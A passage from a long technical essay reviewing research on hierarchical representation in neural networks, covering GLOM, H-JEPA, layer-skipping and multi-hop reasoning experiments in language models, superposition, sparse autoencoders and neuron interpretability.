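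Hinton's earlier solution, capsule networks, reserved a group of neurons for every type of part that might appear in each region of the image. These networks had some success on small data sets but didn't scale well. An eye and a car headlight also had to be either one type of part or two. With one type, identifying the part didn't establish whether it belonged to a face or a car. With two, the network couldn't use the similarity in how each part relates to its whole.

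GLOM, the system Hinton proposed instead, has a column of vectors at every location in the image, with one vector for each level of the tree. A column located on a nostril might hold vectors for a nostril, a nose, a face and a person. The network repeatedly replaces each vector with a weighted average of four others:

- a prediction from the level below
- a prediction from the level above
- the vector's own previous value
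- an average of vectors at the same level in nearby columns, with more weight on similar ones

All the locations on one nose should settle on nearly the same vector at the nose level. Such an "island" of matching vectors represents one node of the tree, so the tree can change while the neurons and weights stay the same.

Hinton stated that his GLOM paper "does not describe a working system", and later attempts to build one have been partial. *Testing GLOM's ability to infer wholes from ambiguous parts* (2022) describes a highly simplified version that formed islands when trained on labelled examples. Garau, Bisagno and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable part-whole hierarchies and conceptual-semantic relationships in neural networks*, built an image classifier with GLOM-like columns. Modi and Rawat (2026), in *Modern GLOM*, still called an implementation of GLOM elusive. They show their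 own system dividing a face into five levels, but leave the measurements for a later paper.

Ordinary vision transformers can learn part of what Hinton wanted to build in. Li and colleagues trained a probe to tell whether two patches belong to the same object. It was right 90.2% of the time with activations from DINOv2-Large, while always answering "different" would have been right 72.6% of the time. When they removed this information from the activations, the network did worse on other tasks, so it evidently uses the information. The result depends on how the network was trained. For MAE, which learns by reconstructing missing patches, accuracy was only 76.3%. Li and colleagues think DINO learns about objects because it has to represent altered views of the same scene similarly, so a choice about training data may have partly replaced the need for a built-in hierarchy.

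A network can represent which patches belong together without representing a tree of parts and wholes. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the signal that patches belong together weakens with distance and on large objects, and that it groups parts with their wholes. A network that only groups a wheel with its car has no separate level for the wheel.

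Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026), in *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies*, tried adding the missing level to DINOv2. They used Slot Attention, a method in which a small number of vectors, or slots, compete to represent different regions of an image. In their better version, seven slots first divided the image into objects, and further slots then divided each object into parts. A language model used the slots to answer questions about images:

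| Input to the language model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 7 object slots, no hierarchy | 47.5% |
| 35 slots, no hierarchy | 48.1% |
| 28 part slots from the hierarchy | 48.6% |
| Original DINOv2 patches | 49.3% |

The hierarchy did slightly better than other slots, but the plain patches worked best. The hierarchy also located only 2.2% of the parts that people had outlined in a separate set of images. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues point out that the training objective, reconstructing DINOv2's features, doesn't favour any particular division. A chair can be one object, or a back, a seat and legs, or many small surfaces, so building in a number of levels doesn't determine what the network will represent at each one.

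### LeCun's hierarchical prediction

LeCun's 2022 proposal is for a hierarchy of predictions rather than object parts. Its basic component is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Such a network might encode the current frame of a video and a later one, and predict the later frame's representation instead of its pixels, so the encoder can leave out unpredictable details. The hierarchical version, H-JEPA, stacks several JEPAs. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), based on LeCun's lectures, explains that the lower level makes detailed short-term predictions and the higher level makes longer-term predictions from fewer details. The proposal was a blueprint and, as *VJEPA* (2026) notes, did not specify a concrete training objective or learning algorithm.

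In October 2026, a group that includes LeCun published a working version. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, trained up to four levels together, each with its own representation and each predicting in steps twice as long as those of the level below. Every level minimizes

loss = prediction error + λ · regularizer

The regularizer keeps the representations spread out. Without it, the encoder could represent every input identically, which would make prediction perfect but leave the representations with no information about the input. To plan, the top level searches for a sequence of steps that leads to the goal. The first predicted state in that sequence becomes the target for the level below. Each level repeats this process down to the lowest, which selects the actual movements.

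In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal in 18% of trials when its predictive network had one level, 73% with three, and 63% with four. Planning with three levels also took less computation than with one. Probes could recover the robot's location from every level, but the position of its legs became harder to recover higher up. The higher levels were therefore more abstract, though nobody specified which details to drop. This abstraction also seems to have helped, since three levels that shared one representation, and so differed only in how far ahead they predicted, succeeded only about half as often as three with separate representations.

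The abstraction appeared only when some things in the data changed much faster than others, as the robot's leg positions do compared with its location. In two tasks that involved moving objects, the rates of change differed by less than a factor of two, and the higher levels discarded little information. The three-level model performed poorly on one of these tasks, pushing a block, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training data.

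In videos of real robots, the background was the easiest thing to predict, so the network represented the scene but not the robot arm, and its plans were worthless. Zhang and colleagues had to add an objective that trained the network to predict the robot's action from two successive states. With this addition, two levels produced better plans than one, but they judged the plans only by how closely they matched recorded human control. They have not yet tested the system on a physical robot.

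## Whether later layers of language models build on earlier ones

H-JEPA has several levels by design. An ordinary language model has only a stack of similar layers, so it contains a hierarchy only if later layers build on the results of earlier ones.

To work out who was married to the performer of "Imagine", a model whose later layers build on earlier ones would use some layers to find the performer, John Lennon, and later layers to get from Lennon to Yoko Ono. If this hierarchical view is right, removing an early layer should change what later layers compute, questions with more steps should use more layers, and a deep model should perform computations that a shallow one can't. If the refinement view is right, a late layer should add much the same thing whether or not neighbouring layers are present, easy and hard questions should use the same layers, and a deeper model should do the same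 work in smaller steps. Liu and colleagues based their case for averaging mostly on measurements of activations and loss, but interfering with a model while it runs is a more direct test.

### Skipping layers

Csordás and colleagues cite several earlier experiments that removed layers from language models, much as Veit and colleagues had deleted blocks from image networks. Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers with little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Lad and colleagues found that removing a layer or swapping two neighbouring ones did little harm, except at the beginning and end of the network. Performance fell more on mathematics in this work, as one would expect if later layers build on earlier ones, because steps in a calculation often depend on earlier results.

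Csordás and colleagues therefore concentrated on mathematics. Their main model was Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and most of their prompts came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They first compared the length of each layer's contribution with the length of the residual stream it adds to:

relative contribution = ‖a_l + m_l‖ / ‖h_l‖

This ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. Some decline is normal, because the stream gets longer as layers add to it and weight decay tends to keep later layers' weights from growing in proportion. But the stream grows gradually, which doesn't explain why the ratio dropped suddenly.

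The direction of the layers' contributions to the residual stream changed at the same point. A layer strengthens existing features when its output points the same way as the stream, erases them when its output points the opposite way, and writes new ones when its output is perpendicular. Most layers before the middle of the network erased features, while those after it strengthened them. This reading is rough, since a layer that erases one feature and writes another will appear only to erase.

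To find out which layers depend on each other, Csordás and colleagues ran each prompt twice, the second time without layer s. For every later layer l, they measured how much its contribution changed:

change = ‖(h_(l+1) − h_l) − (h̄_(l+1) − h̄_l)‖ / ‖h_(l+1) − h_l‖

The bars mark values from the second run. Suppose a layer normally adds the vector (3, 4), which has length 5, and adds (3, 3) after the skip. The difference has length 1, so the change is 1/5, or 0.2. Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest change over all tokens and prompts instead of the average, because a late layer might matter only for the rare problems that need a long computation.

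Layers in the first half strongly affected the layers after them, while layers in the second half did so only weakly. Yet the final prediction depended on the late layers about as much as on the early ones. The late layers apparently contribute to it mostly without using one another's results.

In a second version of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only for the tokens up to some point in the text and measured the effect only on the tokens after it. Skipping layers in the second half of the model made almost no difference, apart from a few at the very top. They conclude that the late layers don't compute intermediate results that the model can reuse later in the text. The measure is somewhat biased towards this conclusion, because a layer can influence later tokens only through the attention layers above it, and a layer near the top has few above it. But layer 41 of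 80 has 39 above it, so the bias can't explain an abrupt change in the middle.

They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. From about the middle of the network onwards, the five most likely tokens increasingly matched the model's final five. This suggests that the second half of the network mainly adjusts the probabilities for the next token.

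*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports the same pattern in models of protein sequences, where skipping late layers also has little effect on later computation. ESM3 was a partial exception, as its weakest layers were at the beginning.

Some later layers build on earlier ones. When Csordás and colleagues subtracted one layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer, most pairs of layers showed little connection, but a few showed a strong one, sometimes between layers far apart. They interpret the strong pairs as mechanisms that span several layers and tokens, such as induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text.

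### Harder problems and deeper models

If a model solves a problem step by step inside the network, longer problems should make more use of later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance e_l for later tokens:

d = Σ l · e_l / Σ e_l

In a four-layer model whose layers have importances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the score is 2. With the importances in reverse order, it is 3. The score stayed flat across the difficulty levels of MATH, a collection of harder mathematics problems, and didn't rise with the number of steps in MQuAKE questions, which combine several facts.

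Tests on single prompts gave a similar result. In the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, Csordás and colleagues replaced one token's vector at one layer with an uninformative average. In an arithmetic problem, every number mattered until about the middle of the network. The numbers that a step-by-step calculation would need last didn't stay important longer than the others.

Csordás and colleagues then compared two separately trained models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B with 28 layers and Qwen 2.5 14B with 48. For each of the 1,344 pairs of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the large model's activations from the small model's. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, so a layer halfway up one model corresponded to a layer halfway up the other. The researchers conclude that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers instead of adding new stages at the end.

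That conclusion is the weakest of the set. The transformers in *A theory of platonic representations in language models* also spread a hierarchical computation across their available layers, so a match at equal relative depth doesn't rule out later layers building on earlier ones. A linear map can also predict most of a vector while missing a small part that contains something new.

The samples were also small. Most of the plots use ten GSM8K problems, and the depth scores use 20 examples per level. MATH's difficulty levels only roughly indicate how many computations must happen in sequence, since a problem can also be hard because it needs an unusual idea.

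Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, applied similar methods to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. One of their measures finds the layer at which contributions switch from erasing to strengthening. For the versions trained to follow instructions, this switch came at the following depths, as a share of all layers:

| Model | Layers | Everyday text (HellaSwag) | Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | Contest maths (AIME 2024) |
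|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 61% | 75% | 71% |
| 7B | 28 | 64% | 75% | 68% |
| 14B | 48 | 58% | 69% | 65% |
| 32B | 64 | 69% | 73% | 69% |

Hu and colleagues consider these shares largely stable across sizes and tasks, although the switch comes later for grade-school maths than for everyday text in all four models. Contest problems are much harder but don't delay it further. Versions trained to write out long chains of reasoning showed no consistent increase either. Their better results apparently come from writing more rather than from doing more in each pass through the network.

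Even when the share is stable, a larger model has more layers before the switch. On GSM8K, there were about 20 such layers in the 1.5B model and 46 in the 32B model. The position of the switch can't show whether those extra layers compose anything.

The estimates also depend heavily on the measure. For the 32B model on GSM8K, two measures based on the logit lens put the transition at 92% and 95% of the depth, instead of 73%. For a small reasoning model, one of these two measures put it at layer 1 on GSM8K but at layers 20 and 24 on the other two tasks. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

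### Depth varies from token to token

A model needs many more layers to predict some tokens than others, which an average over a whole answer hides. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) tracked predictions through the layers of four models with the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens that first translates each layer's activations into a form the output step can read. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions after the first layer were among the ten most common tokens, such as "the" and "of", compared with only about a third of the final predictions. About 80% of these early predictions changed before the last layer.

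Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "Guess-then-Refine". However, the guess may come partly from the lens rather than the model. The lens is trained to match the model's final output, so when the activations contain little information about the next word, its best strategy is to predict a common one. Gupta and colleagues trained another lens with far fewer updates for the most common tokens, and those tokens still dominated the early guesses. This makes a simple bias in the lens less likely but doesn't prove that the model itself uses the early guess.

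The differences between tokens are more informative. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which each have 32 layers, words like "the" became the top-ranked prediction at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. When Pythia recalled a fact whose answer was three tokens long, the first token emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Later tokens are easier to predict once the earlier ones are in place, as with "City" after "New York".

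In multiple-choice tests, the models first collected the permitted answers and then chose between them. Gupta and colleagues confirmed this by copying activations from a sentiment question, whose answers are "positive" and "negative", into an MMLU question, whose answers are letters. The model still answered with a letter when they copied activations at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied them at a late layer. The two stages come in a fixed order, though narrowing a list of options is closer to refinement than to building a new concept.

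*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) tested models on short family stories, each followed by a sentence to complete with a single token. This avoided averaging over long answers. For example, if John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, then Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. Each answer required combining between two and ten relationships, which set the number of steps much more precisely than a difficulty label does.

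In most of the smaller models, the correct answer began to emerge at the same layer for short and long stories. In several larger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4-Reasoning (14 billion parameters), it began to emerge several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones.

Curth and colleagues also changed one relationship in a story and then restored the original vector at one token and one layer. If restoring the vector of the changed word brings back the original answer, later tokens have not yet received the information they need from that word. In longer stories, restoring this vector stopped bringing back the original answer at earlier layers, so the models had started to combine information sooner. A depth score like that of Csordás and colleagues, which rises when later layers matter more, would not detect that a model handles a longer problem by starting earlier.

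The effect became clearer when Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task. When training could change every weight, answers to harder stories emerged in later layers. These models lost their general language ability and did badly on stories longer than those in training, perhaps because they had no unused layers. Adjusting only the attention layers preserved language ability and worked on longer stories, but answers then emerged at similar depths whatever the number of steps. Longer stories also contain more sibling relationships, which often don't change the answer, so success on them doesn't guarantee that a model has followed a longer chain.

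Csordás and colleagues had found something similar in small models trained from scratch on mathematics, where later steps of a calculation used more depth. Fine-tuning a Llama model mostly did not produce this effect. Transformers can therefore learn to use depth for sequential steps, but ordinary training on text seems to encourage this only weakly.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

The best-known evidence that later layers build on earlier ones comes from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The answer, Austin, seems to need two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, but a model could also have memorized the link between Dallas and Austin.

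Researchers trained 30 million features to replace a language model's MLP neurons. Only a few features are active at a time, and people can often name what a feature responds to. The researchers then computed how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the output. In the resulting graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The model also used a shortcut to the answer alongside these two steps.

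Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it produce words that weren't capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

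This last result is hard to explain without composition. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so a model relying only on a memorized link from Dallas to Austin would still have answered "Austin". The later computation evidently used whichever state the intermediate features represented.

The same methods showed that a model can reuse earlier computation at later tokens. When Claude was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it started the second line. Changing these features changed the word at the end of that line. Lindsey and colleagues found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

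These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a fraction of the mechanism. The experiments show that composition happens in a production model, but not how often it happens or how many steps it can include.

### When the second step comes too late

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) examined two-step recall on a larger scale, with questions like the one about the performer of "Imagine". They started with 82,020 questions and excluded any that a model could answer with part of the question missing. A model that named Yoko Ono when asked only for the spouse of "Imagine", for example, might have been using an association instead of two steps. This filter removed 10% to 14% of the questions, depending on the model.

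To find the intermediate answer, they copied activations into a separate prompt that leads the model to describe whatever entity the activations represent. They checked the last token of the song's title for John Lennon, and the last token of the whole question for Yoko Ono. For questions the models answered correctly, these were the average layers at which each first became readable:

| Model | Layers | Intermediate answer | Final answer |
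|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 |

This is the order we would expect from composition. Blocking attention between the two positions often changed the answer. In most cases, at least one of several methods detected information passing from the first position to the last, mostly in the middle layers.

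Biran and colleagues then looked at questions that a model got wrong even though it answered correctly when asked about each of the two facts separately. They suspected that the first step sometimes finishes so late that the remaining layers no longer contain the fact needed for the second. To test this, they took a vector from a later layer, inserted it at the same token in an earlier layer and ran the model from there, which let it use its early layers again. Depending on the model and the token, this corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers.

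The figures are upper limits because Biran and colleagues counted a success if any combination of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 combinations of an earlier and a later layer. Some successes may be accidents, and nobody could use the method without knowing the right combination in advance. Still, the result suggests that many failures happen because of where the model stores a fact, not because it lacks the fact.

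*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) proposes a different cause. In its experiments, transformers failed on combinations of facts that they had not seen together in training. As a remedy, the paper suggests adding trivial examples in which an entity maps to itself. It appears that the output of one step isn't automatically in a form that the next step can take as input.

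Some evidence also suggests that models don't always work through a question's steps in order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examined questions with up to four steps. On four-step questions in Llama 3, the final answer became readable at the last token in an earlier layer than the first intermediate answer did at the subject of the question. If the model worked through the steps in order, the intermediate answer should become readable first. The finding doesn't prove that the model skipped steps, because an intermediate answer may be present before a decoding method can read it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) did find the expected order on two-step questions. Evidence of the intermediate entity was strong by layer 5, and the probability of the final answer rose after that. Given the four-step result, this order can't be assumed to hold for longer questions.

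### Reasoning without writing

Models usually solve long problems by writing out intermediate steps. Each token they write becomes input for another pass through all the layers. An 80-layer model that writes 100 tokens before it answers can send results through about 8,000 layers in sequence, although it must express those results as tokens between passes. Late layers contribute by selecting the tokens. The experiments of Csordás and colleagues keep the text fixed, so they don't measure this contribution.

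A model's performance without written steps may not reliably show how much it can compose in a single pass. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports improvements in reasoning and other areas. If Mythos 5.2 also solved more problems without written reasoning than earlier Claude models, that would fit the view that later layers build on earlier ones, but it wouldn't confirm it.

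A newer model may simply have memorized more answers, or more of the associations that Biran and colleagues had to filter out. It may also make fewer mistakes at each step. Raising accuracy on each step from 80% to 90% raises the share of three-step problems solved from about 51% to about 73%, even if the model can't perform any more steps than before. If the answer is several tokens long, the model also gets several passes, even when it writes no reasoning. Stronger evidence would be newer models completing longer chains when the answer is a single token that they can't have memorized.

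### Running the same layers again

Looped transformers, also called depth-recurrent transformers, get more sequential steps without writing out intermediate text by passing the residual stream through the same layers repeatedly. Ten layers used eight times give 80 steps with the weights of only ten layers. This could help with the failures that Biran and colleagues found, because a fact stored in those ten layers is available again on every pass. When they inserted a vector from a late layer into an early one, they were manually adding part of a loop.

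*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a looped model trained only on the error after its last pass. It argues that this leaves the model free to find its own intermediate steps, whereas training it on every step would teach it to imitate the steps it was given. The intermediate state also stays a continuous vector rather than a chosen word, so later passes can correct an early error.

Csordás and colleagues made a small comparison between standard transformers and MoEUT, a design that shares weights between layers. In the few mathematics examples they inspected, MoEUT used more of its depth, and its use of depth varied more with the input. They also trained versions of both designs that didn't have to learn to predict the question, only the answer. These were the results on multiplication and division problems longer than those in training:

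| Design | Learned to predict question and answer | Learned to predict only the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 41% | 48% |
| MoEUT | 36% | 63% |

Sharing layers helped only when training focused on the answer, so the training objective seems to matter as much as the architecture. This is a problem for looped models trained on ordinary text. Csordás and colleagues warn that if the objective is what keeps models from adapting their depth, recurrence alone won't make them adapt it. A looped model could also use its extra passes to keep refining the same estimate.

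### An experiment that could decide

The layer-skipping and circuit-tracing results are compatible if composition takes only a few layers, most of them in the first half of the network. In the table of two-step questions, the final answer became readable by about the middle of every model. In LLaMA 3 70B, the immediate predecessor of the main model that Csordás and colleagues studied, both steps were readable by about layer 31 of 80. In the cases where the MLPs' updates ever favoured the predicted token, they first did so at layer 68 on average. The second half could therefore be refining an answer that is already present into a precise set of probabilities. However, the decoding method may place the answer too early, because it runs the copied vector through further layers that could complete the second step themselves.

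Evidence that a model can get from Dallas to Austin in two steps doesn't contradict evidence that most of its layers make small, independent corrections, because two steps leave many layers unused. The disagreement is over whether a model uses additional layers when a problem needs more steps. Curth and colleagues come closest to testing this, but their largest models had 14 billion parameters, and their experiments altered relationships stated in the story instead of intermediate results the model had worked out.

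A decisive experiment would combine their controlled problems with the swap that turned Texas into California:

1. Give a large model problems with two to ten steps and single-token answers, using invented facts stated in the prompt, so that memory can't help.
2. Find the activations that represent each intermediate result.
3. Replace one result at a time with a result from another problem, and repeat this at every layer.
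4. Record the last layer at which each replacement still changes the final answer.

Replacing an intermediate result should no longer affect the answer once a later step has used that result. If the model composes steps, the layer where replacement stops mattering should be later for each successive step, and longer problems should use later layers. If the model only refines its prediction, there may be no separate intermediate results, or replacing them may not affect the answer. Repeating the test on models that differ only in depth would show whether extra layers let a model chain more steps.

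Artificial languages make the second step easier, because their intermediate results are known. The Random Hierarchy Model is a simple example of a context-free grammar, a set of rules for expanding each symbol regardless of the symbols around it, and deep networks learned its levels layer by layer. But experiments with such grammars can show only what depth makes possible. Researchers have to test models trained on ordinary text to find out whether those models learn to use their depth in this way.

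## Whether the units of a representation can be read

Researchers have to find the activations that represent Texas before they can swap Texas for California inside a model. The readable-units assumption is that they can find them because single neurons, or other parts they can isolate, each track one property a person can name. Many interpretability researchers came to doubt that single neurons do this, and from 2023 they trained additional networks to find better units. In 2026, several groups argued that neurons had been readable all along.

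### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The most famous one, in an image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes two results from 2023. In one, a rater scored neurons in a small one-layer model out of 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In the other, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

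The leading explanation was superposition. A network with more features to represent than neurons can give each feature its own direction, a particular pattern across many neurons, and let the directions overlap. The smallest example fits three features into a vector of two numbers:

a_1 = (1, 0)
a_2 = (−0.5, 0.87)
a_3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each direction has length 1 and lies at 120 degrees to the other two. The overlap between two directions is their dot product (multiply matching entries and add the results), which is cos 120° = −0.5 for every pair. If the features have strengths z_1, z_2 and z_3, the network stores

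h = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + z_3 a_3

To recover a feature, a later layer takes the dot product of h with that feature's direction and applies the rectified linear function, which turns negative results into zero. If every feature is either absent (0) or present (1), this gives:

| Features present | Stored vector h | Dot products with a_1, a_2, a_3 | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
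| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the threshold removes all interference. When two are present, they weaken each other to half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out.

Superposition therefore works well if features are rare. Suppose each feature is present in a share p of inputs, independently of the others. Two or more then occur together in 3p² − 2p³ of inputs, which is about 0.03% for p = 1%. A network that used one number for feature 1 and the other for feature 2 could not represent feature 3, so it would make an error whenever feature 3 was present, in 1% of inputs. The two arrangements have equal error rates only when each feature is present half the time.

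Larger vectors can hold many more features. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so a network can store far more than 4,096 features with little interference, as long as few are active at once.

But the individual numbers become hard to read. In the example, the first entry of h is 1 when feature 1 is present and −0.5 when either of the others is. The three features share that entry only because they rarely occur together, so knowing what two of them represent gives no clue to what the third represents. If neurons work like this, the features may still be sensible, but researchers have to look for them in directions instead of single neurons.

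### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to find those directions. It rewrites a vector of activations, x, as a few active features from a large dictionary. An encoder first computes how active each feature is:

f = g(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

Here g is usually the rectified linear function, the W's are matrices of weights and the b's are constants, all of which the SAE learns. A decoder then rebuilds the activations as x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. In the early versions, training minimized

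loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes active features, so the SAE learns to use few of them. The columns of W_dec have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by lengthening the columns and shrinking the activations. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k most active features.

The penalty leads the SAE to the right directions. In the example above, a dictionary of a_1, a_2 and a_3 rebuilds each single feature exactly with a penalty of λ. A dictionary with four directions along the axes also rebuilds them exactly, but needs two directions to rebuild a_2, with activations of 0.5 and 0.87 and a penalty of 1.37λ.

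*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. The researchers extracted more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A rater who didn't know which were which scored the features much higher than the neurons for interpretability. In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported in the company's interpretability journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, that they had scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. Some of the features seemed relevant to safety, though the researchers called this work very preliminary.

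SAEs also lose much of what the model has learned. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a thread of forum comments, Bushnaq (2024) pointed out that replacing one layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction usually made the model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Bushnaq thought many people outside interpretability research didn't realize this, perhaps partly because almost all SAE papers reported the damage on a linear scale of loss, where a small change can correspond to a large difference in training computation.

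The features were unstable. Two SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights learned different dictionaries, and a broad feature in a small SAE could split into several narrower ones in a larger SAE. SAEs can also produce readable-looking features from networks with random weights. These results raised the question of whether an SAE finds features the model has or one of many possible ways to divide up its activations.

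### A test of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, worked out what researchers should observe if there is one correct dictionary of features. They assume that a model builds every representation by adding up a few "atomic" features from a very large dictionary. They prove that this dictionary is essentially unique if the inputs are varied enough. Any smaller dictionary that describes the same representations exactly must use at least twice as many features for some inputs.

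They explain this with the example of a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. The word "sidewalktree" would save this person effort. But to describe a tree on its own, the person would have to combine "sidewalktree" with another invented word, "nosidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient once each also appears alone.

The theory predicts that an SAE too small to hold every atomic feature will learn the most common ones, and that larger SAEs will keep these and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They counted two features as a match if the angle between their directions was about 45 degrees or less (a cosine of at least 0.7). Random directions in such large spaces are almost perpendicular, so a match this close is unlikely to arise by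 chance.

- *Size:* Of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs, 72.6% for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match in every one of the five larger SAEs.
- *Training data:* SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. For directions found by principal component analysis, the share was at most 15% and usually close to zero.
- *Parents and children:* In three known hierarchies (the first letters of words, places and biological species), the largest SAEs were best at recovering both broad features and the narrower ones under them.

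A parent feature can weaken and then recover as an SAE grows. In an SAE with 512 features, a general "a" feature responded to 96% of the inputs starting with "ab", 88% of those with "ap" and 99% of those with "as". With 2,048 features, the general "a" feature responded to only 24%, 34% and 39%, because separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" responded instead. In much larger SAEs, the general feature recovered. The dip also disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many active features at once as the largest, so the splitting may come mostly from too strict a limit on active features.

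SAE features can be polysemantic too. One feature in a 4,096-feature SAE responded to both mathematical transforms and the Transformers films. The largest SAE had separate features for the two.

The results make it harder to dismiss SAE features as arbitrary. But about 30% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs did not persist, and Peng and colleagues did not test models that write text. The hierarchies they found are also of categories within one representation, rather than the hierarchy across layers that early deep learning researchers promised. For example, the largest SAE has features for food, potatoes and hash browns, but all three describe the same vector, so they don't show that later layers built the narrower features from the broader ones, or the reverse.

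The atomic theory and most uses of SAEs assume that a feature is a direction and that a stronger activation along it means more of the same feature. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a counterexample by training vectors to change a language model's behaviour. One vector produced a different behaviour at each of four strengths when added to the activations. In another experiment, two vectors each produced one behaviour, but their sum produced an unrelated third. One objection is that gradient descent searched for these vectors, and a model may never produce anything like them in ordinary use. Hewitt replies that nobody has defined which directions are natural. Hewitt acknowledges that many features may still be simple directions, but these results mean that researchers can't assume this of any particular feature.

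### What one neuron contributes

Researchers who returned to neurons in 2026 had one advantage over SAE users, because neurons are part of the model and involve no reconstruction error. In most current language models, a neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, called the gate and the up value, and multiplies them:

activation = silu(gate) × up

Silu is a smooth version of the rectified linear function. It is near zero when the gate is strongly negative and close to the gate's value when the gate is strongly positive. The up value can have either sign, so the activation can too. The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream, so a negative activation subtracts a multiple of that vector. Cammarata calls the two signs a neuron's poles and examines them separately.

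The dispute over these neurons mixes three separate questions: whether a neuron has a single function, how many neurons are active at once, and whether anyone can follow a whole computation.

### Whether a neuron has one job

Cammarata's argument starts with InceptionV1, the image network in which *Zoom In* traced curve and car detectors. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with newer architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. In the retrained network, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

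This is good evidence that superposition did not cause the original network's confusing neurons, because the new network had just as much to represent and no more room. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smallest versions had neurons that were readable but less specific. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular cars. If lack of room forced networks to combine unrelated things, the smallest versions should have had the most confusing neurons.

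The best-known example of superposition also came from InceptionV1. *Zoom In* described a car feature that seemed to spread across a set of dog neurons. The researchers thought the network was storing the feature there so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata, who was one of them, now considers this a mistake because no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons. Cammarata also knows of no second published circuit of this kind.

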